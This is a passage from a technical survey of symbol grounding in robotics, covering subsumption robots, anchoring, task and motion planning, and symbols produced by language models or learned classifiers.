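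Shakey's programmers wrote its feature detectors by hand, so Harnad might not accept that its symbols had meaning of their own. A designer who only wants the right box pushed doesn't need to settle that question, since hand-written and learned detectors are equally useful if they give the right labels. Harnad's proposal is mainly about categories, and a system can't use a horse detector alone to determine whether the horse in front of it is the one it saw yesterday.

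### Brooks's case against the central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to do without most of these symbols. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, attacks the idea that intelligence consists of operations on symbols, with perception merely supplying them. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Traditional AI relies on perception to deliver a symbolic description of the world to a central reasoner.
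2. The right description depends on the task. In a well-known puzzle about a monkey that must reach some bananas, it is enough to describe the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. To decide whether the bananas are rotten, one needs a different description.
3. A central model has to cope with partial knowledge and constant change, which leads to ever more complicated logics and to the frame problem.
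4. The world itself is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot can consult it directly if it senses the right things often enough.
5. Sensing and acting are the hard part of intelligence. Evolution spent billions of years on them, while writing and expert knowledge appeared only recently.
6. Researchers should therefore build robots from the bottom up, with each part connecting perception to action. Brooks reports that the need for traditional symbols then "soon fades entirely".

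The second step is persuasive, and it is close to the adequacy condition for choosing symbols. The fourth works only for things the robot can sense when it needs them. The fifth is weaker, because the time evolution took is a poor measure of how hard something is to engineer. Brooks considers the opposite reading, that the invention of symbols made progress fast, but rejects it because robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own.

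Brooks's alternative is the subsumption architecture, built from layers of simple finite-state machines with timers. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and a higher layer can temporarily block or replace a lower layer's signals. This override lasts only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so the higher layer must keep sending messages to stay in control. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) calls the parts "activity producers" and says they interact mainly through the world rather than through a shared description of it.

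The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest steered it away from obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground without a central model of its body. Herbert wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The program that found a can drove the robot into place but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. So if a person handed Herbert a can, the arm would pull back just as it did when Herbert found one itself.

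Herbert could cope with cluttered desks and with objects moving toward it, which Shakey's carefully prepared rooms did not test. But its goal was spread over many behaviours, so there was no formula in which to replace "can" with "this mug". To make it collect a particular mug, someone would have had to change how it recognised and searched for things. Another of Brooks's programs followed whatever moved, including a trash can on a string and a plastic flamingo, without representing any of them as a particular object.

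Some of the robots stored information about the world. Toto built a map as it explored, with a small group of machines for each landmark and links between neighbouring groups. When a user pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from the goal along these links and guided the robot there. Toto had no central data structure, but its machines stood for places much as symbols do. Brooks later objected to a more specific assumption, that a robot needs a model of separate objects "tracked and identified over time". The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation* quotes this passage.

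### Tasks that need concepts

David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses respond to the right features. But he argued that concepts are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, and make others much easier. His examples include predicting what another agent will do, preparing for events the senses can't yet detect, and following a new recipe or advice. A person wrapping a parcel may also need to work out how much paper to use before cutting it.

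In these cases, the robot cannot sense the relevant fact. Looking at an empty corridor today will not show it that a delivery will block the corridor tomorrow. The same applies to a goal that refers to the past, such as bringing back the cup that someone used this morning. Brooks could answer that robots should master simpler tasks first, and he compares demanding reasoning from his robots to demanding that elephants play chess. That is a reasonable defence of starting with simpler tasks, but it does not show that the same methods will eventually handle Kirsh's examples.

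Brooks acknowledges that both approaches rest partly on hope. His own has no guarantee that simple behaviours will combine as intended, and he lists combining more than a dozen of them as an open problem. Oren Etzioni, in *Intelligence without Robots*, questions the need for robots and proposes operating systems and databases for studying complete agents. Experiments there are cheaper, but they test less of the grounding that concerned Brooks because the agent receives much of its information already in symbols.

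### Symbols defined by role, and robots in three layers

Philip Agre and David Chapman kept something like symbols but defined them by their role for the agent. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It used descriptions such as "the block I am pushing" and "the bee I am chasing" instead of permanent names such as BLOCK17, and found whatever fitted them on the screen at that moment. Marom and Rosman's deictic representation uses the same idea.

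Such descriptions are easy to reuse, because in a new building "the door in front of me" picks out a new door without anyone adding a name to a list. They are also easy to keep current, but what they refer to can change without notice. If a robot is supposed to deliver one particular cup, "the cup on the left" will pick out the wrong one after somebody rearranges the table.

Many robot builders combined planning with fast reactions. Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes a design that several groups reached independently:

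- The controller runs continuously and connects sensors to motors, for example to keep the robot from hitting people.
- The sequencer chooses which behaviour to run and responds to failures, for example by trying another door.
- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route.

Shakey already had separate levels for planning, supervision and movement, and simple reflexes that stopped the wheels. The newer robots ran all three layers at the same time, so they could keep avoiding people while planning. Researchers at SRI also continued to connect planning with action. *High-Level Planning In A Mobile Robot Domain* (Wilkins, 1986) linked a newer planner to a robot's low-level routines, which required extending the planner to represent the robot's world. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) gave a robot explicit beliefs, desires and intentions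 that its program could reason about and change.

### Two identical cups

A layered robot still has to connect a name in the deliberator to the right object in the controller's sensor data. Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti call this problem anchoring. *An Introduction to the Anchoring Problem* (2003) defines it as creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data from the object it names. An anchor contains the symbol, the latest sensor data for the object, and a signature, which estimates properties such as the object's colour and position. A program must find the object, track it while it is visible, and reacquire it after losing sight of it.

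Suppose a robot fills two identical white cups and puts lids on them. Cup 1 contains decaffeinated coffee for someone who must avoid caffeine, and cup 2 contains ordinary coffee. The goal is to bring cup 1 to the office.

1. The robot puts cup 1 down 20 centimetres from the wall and cup 2 at 60 centimetres. It stores these positions in the two anchors.
2. It turns away to fetch a tray. The anchors keep the signatures but receive no new sensor data.
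3. Someone wipes the counter and puts the cups back the other way round.
4. The robot turns back and sees white cups at 20 and 60 centimetres. Cup 1's signature matches the cup at 20 centimetres perfectly, so the robot takes the ordinary coffee.

Every visible property matches the signature, so the program has no evidence of an error. A sharper camera wouldn't help, because the picture is the same whether or not someone swapped the cups. Looking therefore doesn't change the probability of a swap.

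That probability depends on how long the cups were out of sight. If there is a chance p of a swap in each minute, and the minutes are independent, the chance that the cups are in the wrong places after n minutes is

q(n) = ½(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

because two swaps cancel out. For p = 1%, q is 4.8% after 5 minutes, 9.1% after 10 and 35% after an hour, and it approaches 50%. For the goal "bring some cup of coffee", the swap wouldn't matter.

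Shakey used a simple anchoring rule. If the model listed a room's contents as known, the camera program gave any object it found there the name of the nearest object in the model. Otherwise, it gave the object a new name. If someone had swapped two similar boxes in a known room, Shakey would have given each the other's name.

### How long to trust a symbol

A robot should check an action's preconditions with its sensors just before it acts, because the facts the planner used may no longer be true. Shakey, for example, looked through a doorway before entering a room with unknown contents. Its camera was normally off to save power, so each picture could take about ten seconds, and it made sense to check only the facts that the rest of the plan needed. Triangle tables identify those facts, and Nilsson proposed them in *Triangle Tables* (1985) as the basis for a general robot programming language.

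The robot should also refresh its symbols after it acts and whenever it senses something relevant. The result of an action is a prediction until a sensor confirms it. If BLOCK finishes and the model lists the door as blocked, the robot can look at the door to check whether the box covers it. When a fact changes, the program should remove the conclusions that depend on it, as Shakey's did.

The robot needs a limit on how long it relies on each symbol between checks. A wall's label can stay accurate for years, while a label for an open door may be unreliable after a few minutes. Shakey increased its estimate of its own position error when it moved, which accounted for errors caused by movement but did not account for a person moving a box while the robot stood still. For the cups, a time limit makes more sense. If the designer accepts a 5% risk of delivering the wrong cup, the formula allows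 about five minutes out of sight.

When the limit expires, the program should treat the symbol as unknown and choose a check that can settle the question. For two identical cups, the robot needs a label on the lid, a way to test the contents, or an answer from the person who wiped the counter, because the cups would look the same in another picture.

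## Finding motions that satisfy a symbolic goal

A robot with the goal On(cup, shelf) has to use its labelling function L in reverse, because it must find a raw state that makes the proposition true and a way to get there. The acceptable final states are

{ s ∈ S : On(cup, shelf) ∈ L(s) }

Infinitely many placements usually satisfy a symbolic goal such as "the cup is on the shelf", since the cup can stand at any free point on the shelf and face in any direction. The robot can't reach some of these placements, and it can reach others only after moving something else. Task and motion planning searches jointly for a sequence of symbolic actions and the continuous motions that carry them out.

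### A valid plan with no motion

Suppose the cup is on a table and the robot's hand is empty. A planner with STRIPS operators finds a two-step plan to pick up the cup and place it on the shelf, and all the preconditions hold. But the shelf is 60 centimetres wide and contains three cereal boxes, each 14 centimetres wide and as deep as the shelf, with gaps of 4.5 centimetres between and beside them. The cup is 8 centimetres wide, so it doesn't fit in any of the gaps, even though they add up to 18 centimetres. If the robot first pushes one of the outer boxes against the nearer side wall, it opens a gap of 9 centimetres and the cup fits.

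*Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a review of the field by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), gives a similar example in which a kettle occupies the burner where a pot should go. A planner has the "downward refinement property" if every symbolic plan it can produce has a motion that carries it out. Shakey's software relied on this property, but the review finds that it rarely holds in practice. For example, three objects may not fit into the box the plan puts them in, or the grasp that gets a pot off a shelf may not work for setting it down on the stove.

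### Plan skeletons and their constraints

The review describes most methods in a common form. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS, but also has continuous parameters and constraints on them. For picking up the cup, the parameters are:

- q, the robot's configuration, meaning the values of all its joints
- p, the cup's pose, meaning its position and orientation
- g, the grasp, meaning the cup's pose relative to the hand

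The constraints are that the cup is stable at p, that g is a firm grasp, and that a robot in configuration q with grasp g holds the cup exactly at p. The review calls the last constraint Kin, for kinematics.

A plan skeleton is a sequence of actions whose parameters still need values:

move(q₀, τ₁, q₁), pick(cup, p₀, g, q₁), move(q₁, τ₂, q₂), place(cup, p₁, g, q₂)

Given the starting values q₀ and p₀, the planner has to find the configurations q₁ and q₂, the grasp g, the final pose p₁ and the collision-free paths τ₁ and τ₂. These choices affect each other. For example, a grasp from above may work well on the open table but make the hand hit the next shelf up when the robot places the cup.

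Random guessing doesn't work for some parameters. An object's pose and the grasp determine the hand's position and orientation, which take six numbers to specify. For an arm with seven joints, the configurations that put the hand there typically form a curve in a seven-dimensional space, and a random point has zero probability of lying on that curve. Programs therefore use inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles from the desired pose of the hand.

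The review also represents objects as a tree of attachments, so when the robot lifts a plate, the pizza on it moves too. The parcel on Shakey's BOX1 would likewise move with the box, without a special rule in the push operator.

### Feeding the failure back

If the symbolic planner never learns that the cup doesn't fit, it will keep returning the same plan. Methods differ in when they search for actions and when they search for values:

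- Sequencing first: the program finds a complete skeleton, tries to fill in its values, and looks for another skeleton if it fails. This suits problems in which symbolic search is cheap.
- Satisfaction first: the program samples poses, grasps and configurations in advance and plans only with those. If it finds no plan, it samples more.
- Interleaving: the program looks for values as it adds actions. If the beginning of a skeleton has no solution, neither does any longer skeleton that starts the same way.

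When a plan fails, the program should record the smallest set of constraints that cannot hold together. If it records only that this particular plan failed, the planner may add a pointless trip to the window and fail again for the same reason. If the cup starts on a shelf beyond the robot's reach, for instance, the program should record that no configuration and grasp satisfy Kin for the pose p₀, which rules out every plan that picks up the cup from there. For the cereal boxes, it should record that the cup has no free pose while all three boxes are where they are, so the planner has to move one.

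However, most of these programs cannot prove that a set of constraints has no solution. They only fail to find one in the time available, so a recorded failure may be wrong and exclude a plan that would work. The review suggests continuing the search in the background and deleting the record if a solution is found.

### Planning in the now

In *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2010) avoid long plans by committing to a rough plan and carrying out its first step before working out the others. In their main example, a robot must wash object a and put it into storage, a goal written as In(a, storage) ∧ Clean(a). Objects b, c and d are in the way.

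1. At the most abstract level, the planner ignores most preconditions and finds two steps, which are to wash a and to put it into storage.
2. It works out only the washing. Object a has to be in the washer, so the robot must pick it up.
3. A fast geometric routine, called a suggester, proposes a path and computes the swept volume, which is all the space that the robot and the object will pass through. Objects b and c are in this space.
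4. Another suggester proposes parking places for them. Since c also blocks the way to b, the robot moves c and then b.
5. The robot puts a into the washer and runs it. Only now does the program plan the storage step, starting from wherever a actually ended up.
6. Object d turns out to block the way to storage. The robot is already holding a, so it puts a down, moves d, and picks a up again.

At each level, the planner works backward from the goal. For each step, it computes the weakest condition under which the rest of the plan will still succeed, and this condition becomes the subgoal. The symbolic plan represents geometry as a precondition that the volume swept by a motion must be clear of other objects. The planner can treat this like any other precondition and achieve it by moving those objects out of the way.

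Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also had a simulated robot clean and tidy a six-room house. The robot took 65 steps and made 169 plans, the longest with seven steps. Making many short plans instead of one long one greatly reduces the search. With ten choices at each step, there are 10⁶⁵ sequences of 65 steps, but 169 searches of at most seven steps cover fewer than two billion sequences.

The drawback is that the robot acts before it knows whether the rest of the plan will work. The correctness theorem therefore assumes that the robot can undo the effects of its actions, which is reasonable for moving boxes but not for slicing a tomato. It also assumes that the operators describe the domain completely and correctly, and that the goal is reachable. Under these conditions, the robot eventually reaches the goal in a finite domain, though perhaps with detours like the one in step 6. With continuous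 positions, the program can miss a solution because its suggesters try only a few values. *Integrated Robot Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (2012) describes a later version whose logical language can itself refer to poses, grasps, paths and regions.

### A pick-and-place problem in PDDLStream

Many symbolic planners read problems in a standard language called PDDL, in which a designer lists predicates, actions, the initial state and the goal. Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018), in *PDDLStream*, extend it with streams. A stream is a procedure that generates values, together with a declaration of the facts that are true of every value it generates. The planner relies on these certified facts without examining the procedure. For moving objects, the streams are:

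| Stream | Input | Output | Certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| poses | object b, region r | pose p | Contain(b, p, r) |
| grasps | object b | grasp g | Grasp(b, g) |
| ik (inverse kinematics) | b, p, g | configuration q | Kin(b, p, g, q) |
| motion | configurations q₁, q₂ | path t | Motion(q₁, t, q₂) |
| cfree (collision test) | path t, object b, pose p | none | CFree(t, b, p) |

In(b, r) is true when b is at a pose p for which Contain(b, p, r) has been certified. Garrett and colleagues give an example with a block and a goal region. If we replace these with a cup and a shelf, the cup starts at p₀, the robot starts at q₀, and the goal is In(cup, shelf).

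1. The program temporarily assumes that every stream will succeed and creates placeholders for the outputs. A limit on how deeply stream calls can build on each other keeps their number finite. No plan exists below a limit of three, because a path needs a configuration, which needs a grasp. At three, there are 13 calls: one for a grasp γ, one for a pose ρ on the shelf, two for configurations ζ₁ and ζ₂, and nine for paths among q₀, ζ₁ and ζ₂.
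2. An ordinary PDDL planner finds a plan with these placeholders: move(q₀, τ₁, ζ₁), pick(cup, p₀, γ, ζ₁), move(ζ₁, τ₂, ζ₂), place(cup, ρ, γ, ζ₂).
3. The program works out that the plan depends on only six of the 13 calls, and runs those:

   - grasps(cup) gives g₁
   - poses(cup, shelf) gives p₁
   - ik(cup, p₀, g₁) gives q₁
   - ik(cup, p₁, g₁) gives q₂
   - motion(q₀, q₁) gives t₁
   - motion(q₁, q₂) gives t₂

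4. It replaces the placeholders with these values: move(q₀, t₁, q₁), pick(cup, p₀, g₁, q₁), move(q₁, t₂, q₂), place(cup, p₁, g₁, q₂).

Suppose the first inverse-kinematics call finds no configuration, perhaps because the arm can't reach the handle from that side. The program skips the remaining calls and moves the ones it has already tried to a deeper level. It can try another grasp only after it has run out of other plans at the current level and raised the limit.

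If there is a cereal box on the shelf, each movement also needs a certificate that its path doesn't hit the box. If no path passes the test, the two-step plan keeps failing, and the planner eventually finds a plan that moves the box first. Garrett and colleagues tested a case like this, in which a red block kept the robot from grasping a blue one.

The program may also need many attempts to find suitable values for the right plan, for instance if several objects barely fit on the shelf. One version of the algorithm therefore divides its time equally between looking for new plans and trying new values in old ones. In simulated tests where a robot had to pack three to five blocks tightly, this version did better than the three alternatives.

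### Symbolic choices as constraints in an optimisation

PDDLStream generates values piece by piece and combines them. *Logic-Geometric Programming* (Toussaint, 2015) instead treats the whole movement as one optimisation problem, in which the symbolic actions determine the constraints. Toussaint introduced the method for problems with a numerical objective, such as building the tallest stable structure from boards, cylinders and blocks. *Deep Visual Reasoning* (2020) uses the same method with symbolic goals, where a solution is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state and has a feasible motion.

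In the form that Toussaint, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Physics and Stable Modes for Tool-Use and Manipulation Planning*, give, the problem is to minimise

∫ f_path(x̄(t)) dt + f_goal(x(T))

over the path x of the robot and all objects, the actions a₁, …, a_K and the symbolic states s₁, …, s_K. The integral runs from 0 to T, and x̄ stands for the position, velocity and acceleration. Apart from the fixed starting point and any conditions on the final position, the constraints are:

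- h_path(x̄(t), s_k) = 0 and g_path(x̄(t), s_k) ≤ 0 throughout phase k of the movement
- h_switch(x̂(t_k), a_k) = 0 and g_switch(x̂(t_k), a_k) ≤ 0 at the moment t_k of action a_k, where x̂ includes the velocities just before and after it
- s_k is a state that the logical rules allow after action a_k in state s_{k−1}

Once the actions are fixed, the functions h and g are smooth, so a standard numerical optimiser can search for the best path. In the cup example, the action "grasp" adds the constraint that the centre of the grip is inside the cup, and then keeps the cup fixed relative to the hand. "Place" adds the constraint that the cup's centre of mass is above the shelf, and then keeps the cup at rest there. The optimiser chooses the grasp and the final pose together, so it can find a grasp that also suits the placement. *Object-Centric Task and Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2019)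 describes this as an advantage because the program doesn't need to go back and revise earlier choices.

The program still has to search through sequences of actions. In one of the six puzzles that Toussaint and colleagues tested, the search tree contained 12,916 nodes by the fourth action. Their program therefore checks each sequence in three stages. The first takes the least computation and covers only the final pose, the second covers two moments per action, and the third covers the whole path. If a sequence fails an early check, the program discards it along with every sequence that depends on it. The program reliably found solutions after about 50 seconds in five puzzles and about 150 seconds in the sixth.

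A numerical optimiser can get stuck and report that a feasible problem has no solution, and the program may then discard a whole branch by mistake. In repeated runs on one puzzle, the two checks that needed little computation almost always gave the same result, but the check of the whole path was fully consistent for only 11 of 24 sequences.

### What the guarantees cover

Garrett and colleagues prove that, given enough time, PDDLStream will find a plan if one exists that uses only values its streams can generate. If the pose stream produces only upright poses for cups, PDDLStream will never find a plan that requires laying a cup on its side. They also prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, because a stream may run any computer program and no general method can determine whether a program will finish. A user who has waited an hour without a result therefore cannot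 tell whether the shelf is full or the sampler has not yet produced a suitable pose.

Any plan the program returns is correct relative to its model. The review's common formulation assumes that the robot knows the state of the world completely, that actions have predictable results, and that all objects are rigid and have known shapes. Planners that work with probabilities over possible states can drop the first two assumptions. If the real shelf is 2 centimetres lower than in the model, the arm may hit it even though the path passed every collision test. When Garrett and colleagues tested a physical robot, it looked at the scene with a depth camera, made a plan, and carried it out without further sensing. Toussaint and colleagues' planner sometimes proposed throwing a box so that it grazed a ball at a very flat angle. This satisfied the model's equations but required more precision than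 a person could manage.

The formulation also covers only goals about the final state, such as "the cup is on the shelf". To handle requirements on what happens before then, such as "never tip the cup on the way", researchers have combined task and motion planning with LTL.

### A block on a closed lid

Even with a perfect model, the plan achieves the goal only in the sense of the test behind the predicate. For example, take a box with an inside area of 30 by 20 centimetres and walls 15 centimetres high. The block is a cube with sides of 5 centimetres, and x, y and z are the coordinates of its lowest corner, measured from an inside corner of the box. A programmer might define

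In(block, box) = (0 ≤ x ≤ 25) ∧ (0 ≤ y ≤ 15) ∧ (z ≥ 0)

There is no upper limit on z, so that a spoon sticking out of the box would also count as in it. This works well for open boxes, because an object that comes to rest within this area must be lying on the floor of the box or on something else inside. But the result is wrong when the box has a closed lid:

| Position of the block | (x, y, z) | Result of the test | Really in the box? |
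|---|---|---|---|
| on the floor of the box | (10, 8, 0) | true | yes |
| on the closed lid | (10, 8, 15) | true | no |
| on the table beside the box | (40, 8, 0) | false | no |

A planner that looks for the shortest plan is likely to put a block on the lid whenever the lid is closed, since placing the block inside would require opening the lid first. A program that only watched the room might rarely encounter a block on a lid, so the search makes a rare error in the predicate much more common.

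Adding the condition z + 5 ≤ 15 excludes the block on the lid, but the corresponding condition for the spoon would exclude the spoon too. The condition also fails for a box whose lid sits 6 centimetres below the rim, because the top of a block on that lid is at 14 centimetres. A better test would check what the block rests on. The program could follow the attachments down from the block and require that they lead to the floor of the box without passing through the lid.

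The published tests differ in this respect. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez define In(O, R) as true if object O is entirely within region R, so the block on an ordinary lid fails the test if R is the inside of the box. Toussaint and colleagues define "inside" for a box with six inequalities, one for each face, which a point must satisfy with a margin of 2 centimetres. Their "above" for a table uses only four inequalities on the horizontal position of the centre of mass, so on its own it is true at any height. In PDDLStream, whoever writes the pose stream decides what Contain means. Robots using these three systems could therefore receive the same goal, In(block, box), and leave the block in different places.

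### Goals that a language model writes

All these methods need the goal and the initial state written in symbols, and recent systems use language models to write them. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) presents ViLaIn-TAMP, which turns an instruction and an image into a PDDL problem for a two-armed robot. The paper contrasts it with two other systems from 2025. In VLM-TAMP, a vision-language model proposes subgoals for a planner to refine. CaStL uses a language model to translate constraints, but doesn't add geometric constraints when a motion fails.

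People wrote ViLaIn-TAMP's predicates and actions, such as fixture, slice and serve-food. The rest works as follows.

1. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, finds the objects in the image and labels them.
2. GPT-4o writes the initial state from the image and the labels, and the goal from the instruction.
3. A symbolic planner finds a sequence of actions.
4. A motion planner looks for collision-free movements for both arms.
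5. If either planner fails, GPT-4o receives a report and revises the PDDL problem, up to three times. The report on a failed motion names the action, the arm and the cause, such as a collision between the arms. GPT-4o can then add a fact such as CanNotReach(a_bot, knife, knife_holder), so that the symbolic planner looks for another way.

Siburian and colleagues tested the system on five simulated cooking tasks, with nine or ten problems each. A trial counted as successful only if the plan achieved the intended goal.

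| Task | Success | Success with one worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Remove an obstacle and place an object, two arms | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| The same with one arm | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| Slice food | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Slice and serve | 80.0% | 86.0% |

Both columns include the revisions. Without them, the average success rate fell from about 77% to 45%, so a large share of the first attempts were faulty. The blocked location was hardest with one arm, because the robot had to find a free place to put the obstacle down, whereas a robot with two arms could hold it in one of them. Two open models that Siburian and colleagues tried in place of GPT-4o scored about 30% lower on three tasks. On a physical robot, slicing often moved the food to a position where the next grasp failed, and the slices were slippery.

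The failures fell into four classes:

- The system detected objects or locations that weren't there, for example by labelling an apple as a tomato.
- The motion planner found no feasible movement. GPT-4o sometimes failed to correct this because it confused a condition with its negation.
- The symbolic planner found no plan because the predicates were incomplete or contradictory.
- The plan succeeded but achieved the wrong goal, such as moving an object to the plate instead of the cutting board.

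The wrong-goal failures were common in a baseline in which the model wrote the sequence of actions directly. ViLaIn-TAMP had none, which Siburian and colleagues credit to its symbolic planner. This is plausible, because a model that writes only the goal has fewer opportunities to deviate from it. But the planner cannot detect a wrong goal. If GPT-4o writes At(apple, plate) when the user asked for the cutting board, both planners will find a valid solution and nothing will trigger a revision. A revision after some other failure could also change the goal to one that is easier to achieve. The method therefore does not rule out wrong-goal failures, even though none occurred in the 39 different problems tested.

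The user can check the goal for mistakes before the robot moves, since it is usually only a line or two long. But as with the mislabelled water cooler, reading the goal would not show that the object labelled "apple" is really a tomato.

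## Teaching a system to read symbols from images

A person who can tell an apple from a tomato can give a robot the same ability by writing code that looks up the answer in a simulator, training a classifier on labelled examples, or asking a vision-language model. Some systems instead learn the symbols from reward alone, which is harder.

### Code that reads the simulator

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a labelling function for it can be a few lines of code. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write those lines. GPT-4o receives an English description of the task and a picture of the environment, then writes a reward machine, a Python function for each event in the machine, and an English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the result and the first revises it. A person can take over as critic in any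 round.

In one task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. GPT-4o wrote these events:

| Event | What the code checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| has_key | the agent is carrying an object of type "key" | 0.2 |
| is_door_in_env_open | any cell of the grid contains an open door | 0.3 |
| at_goal | the agent's cell contains an object of type "goal" | 1.0 |

If the agent drops the key before it opens the door, the machine goes back one state and deducts 0.2.

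All of this code reads simulator variables rather than images. The prompt lists the variables it may use, including the contents of every cell, the agent's position and direction, and the object it is carrying. Labels computed from these variables take almost no effort to produce and contain no measurement errors. A physical robot with a camera has no such variables. It would need another labelling function to use the trained policy, because the policy's input includes the instruction for the current machine state.

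Mistakes in such code are usually about meaning. For example, is_door_in_env_open works in a world with one door, but in a world with two it is also true when the agent opens the wrong one. For a task with several rooms, GPT-4o defined entered_goal_room as agent_pos[0] < 5, which is true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns. This test works only on maps with the goal room on the left, although the name could apply to any building. Anyone who reads the code can find this mistake, but finding a similar one in a neural network is much harder.

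People corrected the reward machines for three of the environments. One machine didn't account for the agent dropping a key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. With the third, a simulated robot arm learned to grasp an object but not to move it to its destination, until someone rescaled the rewards. The published machine for mining a diamond in a Minecraft-like world still attaches three of its four rewards to transitions that don't exist. This may be a copying error, since the agent learned the task.

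Agents trained with these machines also solved three long grid tasks on which the other methods made no progress. These agents also received the environment's own reward for success, so the generated code guided their learning but didn't have to define success alone.

Creus Castanver and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no access to the simulator's variables. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence, compared each picture of the grid with a description of the goal. The agent made no progress on any task. The researchers suggest that CLIP handles spatial relations poorly and was trained on few pictures like these, in which a red triangle represents the agent.

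### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, train a labelling function from data and then let the agent compute its own rewards:

1. Someone collects trajectories and records which propositions are true at each step.
2. A neural network learns to predict these labels from the raw state.
3. A user writes any reward machine over the same propositions.
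4. The agent learns the task by trial and error. The network supplies the labels, and the agent never receives the true labels or rewards.

They tested this in two simulated worlds:

| | GeoGrid | DrawerWorld |
|---|---|---|
| World | 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes | robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes |
| Raw state | 8 × 8 × 6 array showing colours, shapes and the agent | 78 numbers, mainly positions |
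| Propositions | at a red, green or blue object, a triangle, a circle | drawer open, box lifted, box in drawer |
| Training data | 5,000 random walks of 100 steps | 350 recordings of a person controlling the robot |

A handwritten function supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much work human labelling would take. GeoGrid's data contain about 500,000 steps. At five seconds per step, a person would need almost 700 hours to label them all, although many steps are nearly identical and could share a label.

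An agent rarely opens a drawer and lifts a box by chance, so it also needs reward shaping. A network learns to estimate how soon the agent can make each proposition, and its negation, true, with higher values meaning sooner. GeoGrid requires ten of these estimates. The program combines them for any logical formula by taking the lowest value for "and" and the highest for "or".

This is approximate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target k steps away has a value of 0.9ᵏ. Suppose the nearest red object is a circle two steps away, the nearest triangle is blue and three steps away, and the only red triangle is ten steps away. The values for "red" and "triangle" are 0.81 and 0.73, so "red and triangle" gets the lower value, 0.73, but the correct value is 0.35. The method can overestimate "and" and underestimate "or", but never the reverse. These values only guide the search, and the learned labels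 still determine when the agent has reached the red triangle.

Li and colleagues compared the method with three end-to-end alternatives trained on the same data. Two imitated recorded actions, and the third predicted the rewards for whole tasks. One of the imitators and the reward predictor even knew the test tasks in advance. The table gives average returns according to the true labels:

| Task | Learned symbols | Best end-to-end method | Best possible or best known |
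|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Repeat that tour as often as possible | 5.36 | 0.04 | 5.36 |
| Visit all six objects in a set colour order | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 1,538 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recording contains deliberate contact with more than one box. Without shaping, it earned no reward in DrawerWorld.

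The alternatives had little chance with these data, because a random walk seldom visits three triangles in the right order. The imitators mostly learned to walk at random, and their average return on that task was 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.04 in the data. The experiment therefore shows that learning a few symbols takes far fewer examples than learning whole tasks, but not how the method would compare with robot models trained on enormous datasets. The perception was also easy, since GeoGrid's "images" directly encode the colour and shape in each cell and DrawerWorld has no images.

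A classifier is least reliable in situations that are rare in its training data, and an agent that learns from its own labels may seek those situations out. In DrawerWorld, the agent trained on a reward predictor collected high predicted rewards while its true return was close to zero. With learned symbols, whenever the agent's own reward increased, its true performance also improved, and in GeoGrid the two were almost identical. But a classifier for photographs would have many more opportunities to be wrong.

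Accuracy is also misleading when a symbol is rarely true. If "coffee" is true in one of the office's 108 cells, a classifier that always outputs "no coffee" is correct in 99.1% of cells. A designer should collect extra examples in which the symbol is true, along with near misses such as a tea machine, and count false positives and false negatives separately.

### Asking a vision-language model

A designer who uses a vision-language model only has to write a description of each symbol. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a program inserts the names of objects into each predicate, as in NoObjectsOnTopTable(short_round_coffee_table), and asks the model whether the resulting statement is true, false or unknown. After the first step, the model also receives the previous image, the previous labels and the action the robot took.

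The program treats "unknown" as false, and the effect depends on how the designer words the predicate. If the image doesn't show the tabletop, NoObjectsOnTopTable becomes false and the robot may try to clear an empty table. If the predicate instead meant "there is something on the table", the program would treat the table as empty, and the robot might put a tray down on a cup.

The *ViPlan* benchmark (2025) tests such readings directly, using blocks and household scenes. Some models had close to 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, on "clear", which means that nothing is on top of a block. In the household scenes, even the best models stayed below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable", but they did better on more sharply defined predicates such as "holding" and "inside".

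A designer can ask the model only about "on" and compute "clear" from the answers. With five blocks, a block is clear if none of the other four is on it. If each of those four answers is independently correct 98% of the time, all four are correct about 92% of the time.

The benchmark also included blank images. The results suggest that a model planning directly can get some household tasks right from the text alone, whereas a model reading symbols has to see the scene. A high success rate in direct planning is therefore weak evidence that a model can read the symbols.

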